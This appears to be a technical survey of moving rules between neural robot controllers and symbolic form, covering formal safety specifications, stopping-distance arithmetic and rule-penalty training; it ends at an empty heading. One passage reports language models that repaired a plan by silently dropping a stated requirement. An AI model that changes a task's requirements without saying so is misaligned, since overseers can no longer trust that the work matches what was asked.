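# Extracting rules from neural controllers, building rules into them, and carrying the result onto physical robots

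## Neural controllers, symbolic rules and the two ways between them

A robot's controller is the function that maps what the robot senses to what it does next. In a neural controller, that function is a neural network, a long calculation whose constants come from training. Networks work well with camera images, laser scans and other inputs for which nobody can write out full instructions. But a network may contain millions of constants, and an engineer cannot tell from reading them when the robot will brake.

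Symbolic rules have the opposite strengths. They are explicit statements that people can read and a program can check, such as "if a person is near, stop". Engineers can discuss them and quickly change them, but hand-written rules tend to fail in situations their writers did not foresee. Since about 1990, researchers have tried to move knowledge between the two forms. Rule extraction derives symbolic rules that reproduce, exactly or approximately, what a trained network does. Rule injection makes a neural controller reflect supplied rules.

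### One behaviour in four notations

A wheeled robot that carries parcels along a corridor must stop before it reaches a person. A laser scanner measures the distance ahead, and wheel sensors measure the speed. Twenty times a second, the controller, which machine-learning papers call a policy, takes in these measurements and returns a speed command. The robot moves, which changes the distance, and the controller takes in the new distance at the next step. Engineers call this a closed loop. Mistakes can build up in it because a robot that brakes slightly late at one step faces a shorter distance at the next, perhaps shorter than any in its training.

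If the controller is neural, the numbers pass through layers of simple units. Each unit computes

x_i = σ(Σ_k w_ik x_k + θ_i)

where the x_k are the outputs of earlier units, the weights w and the offset θ are the constants that training adjusts, and σ squeezes the sum into the range from 0 to 1. An early example on a real vehicle is ALVINN, a road-following network with a single layer of units between input and output, which Pomerleau designed at the end of the 1980s to control Carnegie Mellon University's test vehicle. The vehicle was a modified Chevy van, and the network's inputs came from a video camera and a laser rangefinder, as Pomerleau (1991) describes in *Neural network-based vision processing for autonomous robot guidance*.

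Engineers have several notations for the corridor robot's stopping behaviour. The simplest is an if-then rule:

```
IF a person is within 1.5 m THEN set speed to 0
```

A decision tree puts such tests in order, so that every situation leads to exactly one action. Each path from the top of the tree to an action is an if-then rule.

```
Person detected?
  no  -> speed 1.0 m/s
  yes -> distance below 1.5 m?
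           yes -> speed 0
           no  -> distance below 3 m?
                    yes -> speed 0.4 m/s
                    no  -> speed 1.0 m/s
```

A state machine adds memory. With a person 1.8 m away the tree always gives 0.4 m/s, whereas the output of this machine depends on what happened before:

```
DRIVING (speed 1.0 m/s) -> STOPPED   when distance is below 1.5 m
STOPPED (speed 0)       -> DRIVING   when distance has exceeded 2 m for 2 seconds
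```

Temporal logic is a formal language for statements about time. A formula in it picks no action. It separates acceptable histories of the robot from unacceptable ones:

```
G ( near -> F[0,2] stopped )
```

Here G means "always" and F[0,2] means "at some moment in the next two seconds". The predicate "near" is true when a person is within 1.5 m. The formula is weaker than it looks, since a robot that crept forward and paused every two seconds would satisfy it.

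Symbolic form alone does not make a statement readable. Stan, Sciavicco and Napoletano note in *Symbols and Neurons*, a July 2026 review in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research*, that comprehensibility also depends on the statement's size, its logical form and how well its terms match concepts the reader already has. Few people could follow the tree above if it had four thousand endpoints instead of four.

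### What people want the rules for

Extracting rules lets an engineer audit a controller. If a tree extracted from the corridor robot's network shows that the robot brakes at 0.9 m, where the building's safety rule requires 1.5 m, the engineer can see the fault before anyone gets hurt. Shavlik (1994), in *Combining Symbolic and Neural Learning*, gave further reasons to extract rules: the network may have learned something worth knowing, people may want explanations of its later decisions, and another program, such as a planner, may need the result in a form it can process. Readable rules do not guarantee a good audit, though. Stan and colleagues cite experiments with 3,800 participants in which people who saw a transparent model were worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes, apparently because of information overload and anchoring.

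After finding the 0.9 m threshold, the engineer can repair the controller by editing the tree and running it in place of the network, or by putting the correction back into the network.

Proving that a controller meets a requirement is much harder for a neural network than for a small tree. Chiatti, Cochez and colleagues (2026) write in *The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI* that requirements on deep networks are notoriously difficult to check, because verification often relies on simplified assumptions or heavy computation. A proof about a tree extracted from a network applies to the robot only if the robot runs the tree, or if someone also proves that the tree and the network agree wherever it matters.

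Injecting rules into a network also helps it learn from less data. Several groups in the early 1990s found that networks built from prior rules trained faster than ordinary ones and did better on new examples. Shavlik argued that they generalized better because the rules identify the relevant inputs and provide useful intermediate conclusions, such as "person near", for units inside the network to represent.

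### Insert, train, extract, correct

Extraction and injection form a cycle. Towell and Shavlik (1993), in *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, described a "three-link chain" of translating rules into a network's structure and starting weights, training the network on examples, and extracting the revised rules. They tested it on two classification problems from molecular biology. Stan and colleagues describe the same steps as a loop, in which the extracted rules can go back into the next round of training after a person checks them.

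In one round for the corridor robot, the engineer might insert the 1.5 m rule and train the network in a simulator. Extraction might then reveal two thresholds, 1.5 m for people straight ahead and 1.1 m for people who step out of side doors. The shorter threshold may be harmless because the robot already drives slowly near doors, or it may be a fault that the training happened to reward. The engineer decides which, corrects the rules and inserts them again.

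Towell and Shavlik stressed that the inserted rules need not be complete or correct, since training will revise them. This is very useful in molecular biology, where the initial rules are rough guesses. It can be a problem for safety rules, because training can weaken a rule as well as improve it. As a partial remedy, Shavlik mentions changing how training adjusts the weights. Training procedures often pull weights gently towards zero, but in a rule-based network they can pull them towards their starting values instead, which helps to preserve the inserted knowledge.

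The extraction step has weaknesses too. Towell and Shavlik treated each unit as a switch that is either on or off, and looked for combinations of inputs that must turn it on. A direct search for these combinations, even with a cap on its output, gave about 300 rules for each of the two biology problems. Their own method first groups links of similar weight and then produces about one rule per unit, in a form such as "if 3 of these 4 conditions hold". This rule set is much shorter, but it leaves out weak links whose effects can add up, so the rules may fire when the network does not, or the reverse. The method also assumes that a unit that represented "person near" before training still does afterwards.

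### From rule-taught arms to deep reinforcement learning

In an early robotic example, *Integrating neural networks and knowledge-based systems for intelligent robotic control*, Handelman, Lane and Gelfand (1990) set out to teach a two-link arm a particular swing. A rule-based program first worked out a successful swing using only rules. Neural networks then trained on the rule-driven swings and took over the task. The program continued to monitor the networks and brought the rules back whenever a change in the arm or its surroundings made retraining necessary. The results came from simulation, so they don't show how the scheme would perform on a physical arm.

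*Combining artificial neural networks and symbolic processing for autonomous robot guidance* (Pomerleau, Gowdy and Thorpe, 1991) describes a driving system in which separate networks handled reactive tasks such as staying on the road, while rules and a map determined which network should steer. The system could follow a route, turn at intersections and stop at its destination, which Pomerleau et al. considered difficult to achieve with networks alone.

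Other researchers combined rules with reinforcement learning, the method behind many of today's neural controllers. The controller acts and receives a score called the reward, possibly much later. Training then adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely, without anyone supplying the correct action. It usually aims to maximise the discounted sum r_t + γr_(t+1) + γ²r_(t+2) + …, where r_t is the reward at step t and γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The corridor robot might earn points for each delivered parcel and lose many for moving fast near a person.

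In *Learning and tuning fuzzy logic controllers through reinforcements*, Berenji and Khedkar (1992) showed that a rule-based controller could improve even when its only feedback was a signal that it had failed. Its rules were fuzzy, meaning that a term such as "near" holds to a degree between 0 and 1, so training can shift the term's boundaries smoothly. One network selects actions and another evaluates situations. In *Using Fuzzy Logic for Performance Evaluation in Reinforcement Learning*, they then initialized both networks with rules, thirteen for the action network and ten for the evaluator, on the task of balancing a pole on a moving cart. The system learned one to two orders of magnitude faster than with a randomly initialized evaluator.

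In the same paper's second task, backing a truck up to a loading dock, the researchers sometimes damaged the initial rules so badly that training could not quickly repair them. Training then raised the internal score by shifting the meaning of the label "good", and the driving did not improve as intended. The paper proposes hard limits on the labels or a slower learning rate for them. Anyone who reads rules out of a trained network faces the same hazard, because a familiar word in a rule may no longer have its original meaning.

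In the mid-1990s Thrun, in *Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations*, dropped the assumption that single units mean anything. He analysed the network as a whole, by propagating ranges of values through its layers to prove that every input in a given region leads to the same answer. His test network modelled the geometry of a five-joint Mitsubishi arm, and the rules separated safe joint positions from those in which the arm would hit the table. (It was a model of the arm, and did not control it.) One rule needed limits on only two joints and covered 17.1% of all configurations. Full coverage was another matter:

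| Rules extracted | Share of configurations covered |
|---|---|
| 10 | 30.2% |
| 100 | 47.8% |
| 1,000 | 61.6% |
| 10,000 | 84.4% |

The rules became more specific near the boundary between safe and unsafe, where the tip of the arm was close to the table. This is where an operator most needs them. Thrun doubted that every network has a compact and accurate rule set, and wrote that "neural networks are their own best description".

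Deep reinforcement learning, which uses rewards to train many-layered networks, spread in the 2010s from video games to simulated and physical robots. It made Thrun's problem the normal case, since these networks are far larger and seldom start from rules. Much later work on extraction therefore ignores individual weights and trains a simple model, such as a decision tree, to imitate the network's outputs.

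### The present division of the field

Stan and colleagues sort 273 studies from January 2017 to June 2025 by the point at which symbols enter.

| Class | Where the symbols act | Studies | Example for the corridor robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction | After training, with the network unchanged | 79 | A decision tree fitted to the network's speed commands |
| Injection | Before or during training | 71 | A penalty in training for moving while a person is within 1.5 m |
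| Hybrid | Inside the running system, as part of computing its output | 123 | A network detects people and a written rule sets the speed |

They define extraction as a procedure that leaves the network unchanged and returns a symbolic object whose behaviour approximates the network's on a stated range of inputs. The object must also have an explicit meaning that people can interpret. The standard way to inject rules is to minimize L(θ) + λL_sym(θ; C), where θ now stands for all the network's constants, L is the ordinary training error, L_sym measures how badly the network violates the rules C, and λ sets how much violations count. A large λ makes the network follow the rules more closely but can reduce accuracy if the rules are wrong or incomplete. Even then, the penalty only discourages violations. To guarantee that a rule holds, designers have to build it into the network as a hard constraint.

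The boundaries between these categories are not sharp. A robot engineer would see a component that checks each command and overrides the unsafe ones as another way to impose a rule on a network, but in this scheme it is closest to the hybrids. The counts show a move since 2020 towards systems with symbols built in, while extraction has levelled off. They are weak evidence about robots in particular, because the review covers all of deep learning, from medicine to recommender systems, and its table of robotics examples has four entries, two of which concern perception.

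### Leaving the simulator

Developers usually train neural controllers in simulation first, where a robot can crash thousands of times without damage. The value of the rules then depends on whether they still work on a physical robot and what anyone can guarantee once they are running there.

If the corridor robot is moving at 1 m/s, and its brakes act after 0.2 seconds and slow it at 1 m/s², it rolls 0.2 m during the delay and 0.5 m while braking. If a person stands 1.5 m away when the rule fires, the robot stops 0.8 m from them after 1.2 seconds. If a wet floor halves the deceleration, the robot travels 1.2 m and stops 0.3 m from the person after 2.2 seconds. The controller obeys the if-then rule both times, but the temporal-logic formula with its two-second limit holds only on the dry floor. Perception can also defeat a rule. If the scanner misses a person, "near" stays false and the robot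 drives on. Ugur, Ahmetoglu and colleagues point out in *Neuro-Symbolic Robotics* that a correct plan can still fail if its symbols are too coarse for the scene.

Chiatti and colleagues describe a range of guarantees. The range starts with networks trained without any stated requirement, which need testing from outside. It continues through requirements that act as soft or hard constraints during training, then checks after training, and ends with designs that satisfy a requirement by construction. Claims about the software get stronger along this range, but they still depend on a description of the world. Thrun's rules were provably true of his network, but they held for the physical arm only as far as the network represented the arm's geometry correctly. A two-second guarantee for the corridor robot would have to assume a braking deceleration, and someone would have to keep checking that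 the floor still allows it.

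## Writing a safety rule that a machine can check

A program cannot check the rule "do not hit people" in advance, because a bumper registers contact only after the robot has hit someone. Engineers therefore replace the rule with a condition on quantities the robot can measure beforehand, such as distance and speed, and write that condition in a formal language.

### From a sentence to a distance

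Suppose the corridor robot is driving at speed v when a person comes into view. During the reaction time t the brakes have not yet acted, so the robot covers a distance v·t. It then slows at a constant rate a. Stopping takes v/a seconds at an average speed of v/2, which adds v²/(2a). The stopping distance is therefore

d = v·t + v²/(2a)

*Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* (2026) uses the same braking model for ISO 10218, the international safety standard for industrial robots.

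If v = 1.0 m/s, t = 0.1 s and a = 2 m/s², the robot needs 0.10 + 0.25 = 0.35 m to stop. At 2 m/s it needs 1.2 m, more than three times as far. These numbers are illustrative, and the brakes are better than the ones that took 0.7 m to stop the robot on a dry floor. Payload and wear, like a wet floor, change t and a, as *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026) points out, so engineers have to recalculate the distance for the physical robot.

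The calculation covers only the robot's own motion. ISO 13855, a standard for placing protective sensors around machines, sets a walking person's approach speed at 1.6 m/s, according to *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026). At that speed, a person walking towards the corridor robot covers 0.96 m in the 0.6 s the robot takes to stop. Including the distance the robot travels, the two need to be 1.31 m apart when the person comes into view.

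ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for robots that work near people, has a fuller formula, which *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework* sets out:

S = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

The first three terms are the person's movement, the robot's movement before it brakes, and its braking distance. C allows for a person reaching into the protected zone, and the two Z terms allow for errors in locating the person and the robot. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (2026) reports that the 2025 edition of ISO 10218 puts these formulas in a normative annex, which makes them requirements of the standard. The same arithmetic applies to a corridor robot, though it is not an industrial arm. A threshold of 1.5 m would leave it 0.19 m for C and the two Z terms.

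### What each rule language can express

An if-then rule over predicates, such as "if a person is within 0.35 m, set the speed to 0", applies to a single moment. It cannot express "after" or "until" unless other software tracks the past and supplies it as an extra predicate.

Linear temporal logic (LTL) describes sequences of moments, each with a list of the predicates that are true at it. Besides G, it has F without a time limit (eventually), X (at the next moment) and U (until). Schön, Banse and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI*, give the example of a robot that must stay out of parking lot 2 whenever it has been at street 5, until it reaches house 4:

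```
G ( street_5 -> ( !parking_lot_2 U house_4 ) )
```

The exclamation mark means "not". "Until" is stricter here than in everyday English, because A U B also requires B to happen at some point. If an engineer writes that the corridor robot must stay stopped until the way is clear, the robot violates the rule when a person never moves out of the way, even if it stays stopped. A variant called weak until removes the requirement that B happen. LTL also doesn't measure elapsed time, so "eventually" may mean in a second or in a year.

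Signal temporal logic (STL), which Maler and Ničković introduced in 2004, adds measured quantities and deadlines. Each predicate compares a real-valued function of the system's state with a threshold, and each temporal operator has a time interval (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2025, *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*). One of Maler and Ničković's examples requires a signal to drop below 1 within 600 time units of a trigger and then stay below 1 for at least 300. The corridor robot's two-second stopping formula also requires STL.

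| Language | A rule it can express | What it cannot express |
|---|---|---|
| If-then rules | If a person is within 0.35 m, set the speed to 0 | Order and deadlines |
| LTL | After stopping for a person, stay stopped until the way is clear | Distances and seconds |
| STL | Always keep at least 0.35 m away, and stop within 2 seconds of a person coming near | How likely a violation is |

### Measuring how nearly a rule failed

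A yes-or-no check doesn't show how close a signal came to breaking a rule. In *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals*, Fainekos and Pappas (2009) plotted two signals that satisfied the same rule, one comfortably and the other so narrowly that a little noise made it break the rule. They defined robustness as the size of the disturbance a signal can tolerate before the result of the check changes.

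In practice a program computes a cautious estimate of this number directly from the formula, using rules like those in *Optimizing Demonstrated Robot Manipulation Skills for Temporal Logic Constraints* (2022). For a predicate such as d ≥ 0.35, the value is d − 0.35. "Not" reverses the sign, "and" takes the smaller of two values, and "or" takes the larger. "Always" takes the smallest value over the time interval, so "eventually" takes the largest. For the rule G(d ≥ 0.35) and three measured distances:

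```
distance (m)       0.90    0.50    0.40
minus 0.35        +0.55   +0.15   +0.05
always = minimum  +0.05
```

The robot obeyed the rule with 0.05 m to spare. A fourth reading of 0.30 m would lower the value to −0.05, which violates the rule.

Fainekos and Pappas proved that any signal that stays within the estimated margin of the measured one also satisfies the rule. A margin of 0.05 m therefore covers errors of less than 0.05 m in every reading, but it may not cover movement between readings. Even at twenty readings a second, the robot and a walking person can get 0.13 m closer from one reading to the next.

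Software such as *RTAMT* (2020) computes robustness while a system runs, and training can use the value as a reward. But a robot that came within 0.40 m of someone once gets the same value as one that did so all day, because the robustness of an "always" rule depends only on the worst moment. A rule that joins a distance and a speed with "and" also compares metres with metres per second, so someone has to choose a common scale.

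### Where rules come from

Engineers write many rules by hand, starting from a list of hazards. Others come from safety standards, sometimes with a formula. Rules for road vehicles can also come from traffic law, but a phrase such as "a safe distance" has to be converted into numbers, just as "do not hit people" does.

Programs can also infer rules from demonstrations, which is called specification mining. If people steer the corridor robot through a hundred deliveries and never come closer than 0.6 m to anyone, the program may return the rule "always at least 0.6 m". One careless driver who passes someone at 0.2 m would loosen the rule to 0.2 m. Mined rules only describe what the demonstrators did, so someone still has to decide whether that behavior was acceptable.

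Accident records include failures that are missing from good demonstrations. *World2Rules* (Wang, Patrikar and Scherer, 2026) learned rules about runway collisions from incident reports and routine airport traffic. Aviation experts first fixed the list of predicates for describing a scene. A language model then turned each report into facts, such as which aircraft was landing on which runway, and a second model did the same for images of normal traffic. Finally, a search program looked for rules that matched the incidents but none of the normal scenes.

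The two models sometimes extracted wrong facts, so the system checked its evidence. It paired each report with a normal scene and discarded the pair if no rule could distinguish the report from the scene. It then added the remaining pairs one at a time, dropping examples that didn't fit with those it had already accepted. Finally, it deleted rules that explained few incidents. From 300 reports it produced 15 rules, including one that flags a collision risk when an aircraft crosses a runway while another is landing on it.

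On 44 dangerous and 44 safe test cases, the rules caught 39 of the dangers (88.6%) and raised no false alarms. Their F1 score, which combines missed dangers and false alarms, was 94.0%. Rules that GPT-4o wrote directly from the reports scored 70.4%, and a single run of the search program without the staged checks scored 50.8%. The system caught far fewer dangers, 36.4%, when it had only ten reports.

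Missed dangers are the more serious error in a safety rule, so five out of 44 is too many for these rules to be used alone. A hand-written rule set with the same predicates got every test case right, so the vocabulary did not cause the errors. The researchers labelled the test cases by hand, so the score does not include perception errors. The rules describe one moment at a time and cannot express a deadline.

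### Translating plain language

Language models can draft a formula from an ordinary sentence, and several groups have measured how often the draft is right. Schön and colleagues compared large cloud models with their own small translator on commands for a wheeled mine rover and on a harder set of nested formulas. The translator either picks answers to fixed questions, such as whether the robot must avoid a place, or builds a nested formula one level at a time. It runs on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer, and takes about a second for a rover command. In *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, Newcomb and Ochoa (2026) gave fifteen requirements from software documents to six older models, five times each.

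*ReasonSTL* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2026) covers translation into STL, which also requires converting "within half an hour" to 1,800 seconds and 10,000 feet to 3,048 metres. The system uses a calculator for these conversions. *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) combines a language model with automatic checks on the formula.

| Study | Text translated | Correct formulas |
|---|---|---|
| Schön and colleagues | Mine rover commands | Claude Opus 5.5 97%, GPT-6 Astra 96%, small translator 95% |
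| Schön and colleagues | Sentences for nested formulas | Claude Opus 5.5 74%, GPT-6 Astra 73%, small translator 66% |
| Newcomb and Ochoa | Software requirements | 63% to 83% at the first attempt, depending on the model |
| Ye and colleagues | English requirements with units and deadlines | ReasonSTL 53%, Claude Opus 4.7 53%, DeepSeek-V4 50%, as judged by people |
| *NeuroNL2LTL* | Sentences that depend on context | 28% |

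The results in the table come from different models and tests, so they can't be used to rank the systems. They suggest that translation works well for short commands with a fixed vocabulary and much less well for text with nested conditions, units or unstated context. The rover result may also overstate how well the translators perform, because a language model paraphrased the test commands and real operators may phrase theirs less neatly.

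Formal checks catch few of these errors. In *NeuroNL2LTL*, 86% of the outputs were grammatical, possible to satisfy and not trivially true, but only 28% had the intended meaning. Because a planner that follows a wrong formula perfectly is still wrong, *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026) limits its correctness claim to the translated rule, the modelled actions and the grounding, the separate problem of deciding from images or other sensor data whether a predicate holds.

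Asking a person to read the formula is not a reliable safeguard. Siu, Leahy and Mann (*STL*, 2023) asked 62 people whether given rules would guarantee that a team won a simulated game of capture the flag. They chose among three answers and were right 45% of the time. They tended to accept rules that allowed the team to lose, and presenting the rules as English text or decision trees made no significant difference. People who knew formal methods did somewhat better but were often overconfident. A more reliable method is to have people label concrete histories of the robot's behavior as acceptable or unacceptable, then use a program to test whether the formula classifies them the same way.

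### How rules go wrong, and how to catch it

The 0.35 m rule doesn't account for people who are walking. To find such gaps, an engineer can have a solver search for a sequence of events in which the moving robot obeys the rule and still hits someone. Here the solver would quickly return a case in which a person 0.35 m away is walking towards the robot at 1.6 m/s. The search can find this case only if the model of the corridor includes moving people.

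Rules can also conflict. "Stay 1.31 m from everyone" and "hand the parcel to the recipient" cannot both hold if the robot's tray is half a metre long. A satisfiability checker determines whether any history could satisfy the whole set of rules. *A Tree-Shaped Tableau for Checking the Satisfiability of Signal Temporal Logic* (2025) presents a procedure for checking rules written in STL. Such checks can be very slow for large rule sets.

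A language model that repairs a plan may hide a conflict by dropping a requirement. *From Natural Language Intent to Executable Control* (2026) describes a task in which two trucks had to move in parallel. After reports of possible collisions, the models sometimes sent the trucks one after the other. The new plan was safe, so the control software raised no error. Keeping "in parallel" as a separate formula and testing the final plan against it would expose the change.

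A robot may be unable to obey rules that pass the satisfiability check. The rule "always at least 0.35 m" is consistent, but anyone can break it by walking up to a parked robot. A stronger check, called realizability, tests whether some controller could satisfy the rules whatever people do. The engineer can repair this rule by applying it only while the robot is moving and assuming, for instance, that nobody first appears closer than 1.31 m. Someone stepping out of a doorway may violate that assumption. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) warns that a formally valid plan can miss what the user meant by safety when its assumptions do not match the surroundings.

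A robot that never leaves its charging bay satisfies most stopping rules. To catch this, engineers can evaluate the rule set on a log of a robot that stays still all day. If every rule holds, the set needs a requirement to make progress. Sun and Shoukry (2022), in *Neurosymbolic Motion and Task Planning for Linear Temporal Logic Tasks*, write a navigation task as two parts joined by "and":

```
F[0,H] at_goal  &  G[0,H] !in_obstacle
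```

H is the time limit. For the corridor robot, the first part might require a delivery within ten minutes. A person could block the corridor for longer than that, so the engineer has to repeat the realizability check and decide which rule to relax.

Exceptions cause trouble even when somebody has written them down. Newcomb and Ochoa's hardest requirement allowed a manual override except under two conditions, and the models translated it correctly only 17% of the time. The equivalent for the corridor robot is "the robot may move except when a person is near", with this faulty translation:

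```
G ( !near -> may_move )
```

When a person is near, the left side is false, so the implication is true whether or not the robot may move. The formula therefore omits the prohibition, G(near -> !may_move). One test history with a person near and the robot free to move is enough to expose the error, because it violates the original sentence but satisfies the formula. "Unless" is also easy to mistranslate. In an aerospace requirement that *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (2025) examines, GPT-4o treated it as a simple negation when it meant "until".

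Exceptions that nobody wrote down are harder to find because they don't appear in the formula. For example, if the robot has pinned someone against a wall, the distance is zero, so the stopping rule holds the robot in place when it should back away. Engineers can look for such cases by checking the rule against records of normal operation and incident reports, the two kinds of record that Wang and colleagues used. If a normal run breaks the rule, an exception may be missing. An incident in which the robot obeyed the rule throughout suggests that the rule failed to cover a case or made things worse.

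## Building rules into a neural controller

Engineers can build a finished rule into a neural controller by setting it in the network's weights, penalizing violations during training, tying it to the reward, or writing it into the instructions that a large model receives. Most of these methods make violations rarer but don't rule them out, and each method fails differently.

### Rules as starting weights

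The most direct method is to write the rule into the network before training starts. Towell and Shavlik (1994), in *Knowledge-Based Artificial Neural Networks*, give the full recipe for this step of their insert, train and extract cycle. Each rule becomes one unit. A condition that must hold gets a link weight of 4, and a condition that must not hold gets −4. The unit then subtracts 4(P − ½), where P is the number of conditions that must hold. For "near and fast imply brake", P is 2, so the unit has a bias of −6. The squeezing function is σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x), which gives:

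```
near  fast   weighted sum      output
 1     1     4 + 4 - 6 =  2    0.88
 1     0     4 + 0 - 6 = -2    0.12
 0     0     0 + 0 - 6 = -6    0.002
```

For an "or", the unit subtracts only 2, so one true condition is enough. Two rules with the same conclusion need separate units. A single unit that took the inputs for both "near and fast imply brake" and "steep and wet imply brake" would also fire when a person was near and the floor was wet, even if the robot was moving slowly.

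The units' outputs are close to 0 and 1 but don't reach them, and the difference grows along a chain of rules. A rule that needs two conclusions of 0.88 produces 0.74, and a rule that needs two of those produces 0.48, which is no longer clearly true. Larger weights would bring the outputs closer to 0 and 1, but standard training barely changes a unit with such an output, even when the output is wrong. Towell and Shavlik settled on a weight of 4 by experiment and switched to cross-entropy, an error measure that corrects these mistakes more strongly.

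They also added links with a weight of zero from inputs that the rules don't mention, so that training could add conditions the rule writers had missed. These links can also override the rule. Suppose deliveries marked "urgent" earn more reward in training, and the weight of the link from "urgent" to the brake unit drifts from 0 to −3. With a person near and the robot moving fast on an urgent delivery, the sum is now 8 − 6 − 3 = −1 and the output is 0.27. The robot no longer brakes, although both original weights are still 4.

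Opitz and Shavlik, in *Heuristically Expanding Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, report that when rules are missing, training can corrupt even the initially correct rules. Their program, TopGen, searches for places to add new units so that the network has somewhere else to store the missing knowledge.

The penalty for moving away from the starting weights, which Shavlik suggested as a remedy, has this form:

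λ Σ (w − w_start)² / (1 + (w − w_start)²)

Each term in the penalty levels off at λ however far the weight moves, so the penalty discourages small drifts but can't hold a weight in place when moving it would greatly reduce the training error. Freezing is stricter, and in one of their networks Towell and Shavlik fixed the weights and biases of units that represented definitions. A frozen brake unit would keep computing its rule correctly, but later layers can learn to ignore it if it sits in the middle of the network.

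Designers can fix the whole path from rule to output. In *From MLPs to Logic*, Alsowail, Ho and Mackie (2026) extracted rules from trained medical classifiers and compiled them into a network that can only give answers its rules allow. On breast cancer data, four rules reached 92% accuracy, compared with 94% for the original network. On a diabetes dataset, eight rules reached 73%, compared with 77% for the original. Fixing the path keeps the rules from drifting but also from improving with experience.

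### Decision trees that go on learning

Silva and Gombolay brought rule-based starting weights to reinforcement learning. In Silva and Gombolay (2019), *Encoding Human Domain Knowledge to Warm Start Reinforcement Learning*, a person writes a decision tree and a program converts it into a network called a ProLoNet. Each test in the tree becomes a soft switch

D = σ(α(w·x − c))

where x holds the sensor readings, w picks out the relevant one, c is the threshold and α sets how sharp the switch is. The network multiplies the switch values along each path to get the probability of reaching each endpoint, and combines the endpoints' preferred actions in those proportions.

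For the corridor robot's rule "if the distance d is below 1.5 m, stop", the switch is σ(α(1.5 − d)). In Silva and Gombolay's experiments, α starts at 1. With a person half a metre away, that gives "stop" a weight of 0.73 and "drive" the other 0.27. With α = 10, "stop" would get more than 0.9999. The units matter too, because the same rule in centimetres would be almost perfectly sharp at α = 1. Some softness is deliberate, since it lets the robot try alternatives and learn from them, but a designer who wants the robot to stop from the first day needs to check how much weight the initial α gives to "stop".

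Training can then change every part of the rule. If the reward for fast deliveries outweighs the penalty for near misses, training may lower the threshold from 1.5 m to 0.9 m, reduce α, or shift the "stop" endpoint towards "drive". The tree can also grow. The program keeps a deeper copy with extra random branches, and replaces an endpoint with a branch when the branch leads to more decisive actions.

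This freedom is also why the method works so well. In the full game of StarCraft II, a strategy video game, ProLoNets with hand-written rules won 11% to 14% of games before training. After training, they won every game against the two easiest computer opponents, 82% against the medium one and 26% against the hard one. None of the other learners won a game, including one that imitated the same rules and one that used them only to lay out its network. The training procedure also undid any update that lowered the chance of winning. Engineers could protect a stopping rule the same way, by rejecting any update that causes violations in a fixed set of tests.

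The starting rules have to be reasonably good. When Silva and Gombolay flipped the signs of roughly 5% of a ProLoNet's starting values in a smaller StarCraft task, its average reward fell from 8.9 to 5.1. A ProLoNet with random starting values scored −1.3.

### Penalties for breaking a rule

A penalty in the training error needs a number for how badly the network breaks a rule. To compute it, the designer gives each predicate a soft truth value between 0 and 1, as in fuzzy logic, and replaces "and", "or" and "implies" with arithmetic. One common choice multiplies the values joined by "and". For "A implies C" it uses 1 − a + a·c, one of the formulas that *Analyzing Differentiable Fuzzy Logic Operators* (2020) examines. Suppose the network gives "near" a value of 0.9, "fast" 0.8 and "brake" 0.3:

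```
near and fast        0.9 × 0.8          = 0.72
violation            0.72 × (1 - 0.3)   = 0.504
truth of the rule    1 - 0.504          = 0.496
loss                 -ln(0.496)         = 0.70
```

Training lowers the loss by changing whatever it can. Raising "brake" by 0.01 lowers the loss by about 0.014, but so does lowering "near and fast" by 0.01. If "fast" falls because the robot slows down, nobody is worse off. If "near" falls because the layers that process the camera image now place people farther away, the loss improves while the robot becomes more dangerous. Designers can prevent this by computing "near" from the laser distance with a fixed formula that training can't alter. (Systems such as NEUPRO, which trains perception through rules, use this route on purpose.)

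*Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026) tests for the same loophole with handwritten digits. The network sees no labelled sixes and has to learn them from a rule about how the image looks when rotated, since a rotated six resembles a nine. It can satisfy the rule without learning anything about sixes, by never classifying the rotated image as a nine. The researchers therefore record how often each part of the rule holds, as well as the network's accuracy on all digits. For the corridor robot, the equivalent check is whether "near" became rarer on the same recorded scenes after rule training.

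No method of turning logic into a loss has every desirable property, according to proofs cited in *A General Framework for Property-Driven Machine Learning* (Flinkow, Casadio and colleagues, 2025). For instance, if "and" takes the smaller of two values, improving the larger one has no effect. The paper tests several methods on a small network that steers a simulated gliding drone along a sloping line by shifting its centre of mass. Each training step searched for the input that broke the rule most badly, then reduced the violation there.

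The table gives the results for DL2, a loss that grows the more each inequality is violated. "Worst-case" refers to the inputs the search found. The last column gives the network's typical steering error as a percentage of its full output range. Without rule training, this figure was 3%.

| Rule for the drone | Obeyed on random inputs, before → after | Obeyed on worst-case inputs, before → after | Steering error after |
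|---|---|---|---|
| Far above the line: pitch down | 97% → 100% | 34% → 98% | 6% |
| Close to the line at a suitable angle: steer moderately | 23% → 100% | 0% → 95% | 9% |
| Just above the line and diving fast: pitch up | 0% → 100% | 0% → 95% | 10% |
| Close to the line: similar inputs give similar outputs | 58% → 100% | 0% → 72% | 15% |

All four trained networks would have scored perfectly in a test on random inputs. The worst-case search found violations in each of them and may have missed others. The percentages are all multiples of 1/64, which suggests a small test set, so even the perfect scores are weaker evidence than they appear. A different loss raised the last rule's worst-case result to 94%, but the steering error rose to 18%. Flinkow and colleagues write that such methods offer almost no formal guarantees.

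The choice of loss also affects how well test results predict whether a rule can later be proved. *Quantitative Linear Logic for Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Verification* (2026) builds its logic from operations that machine learning already uses, such as sums. With this logic, a network's results under worst-case attacks correlated well with whether verification software could prove the rule, and the paper reports that this set the logic apart from competing methods.

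### Temporal rules on a physical arm

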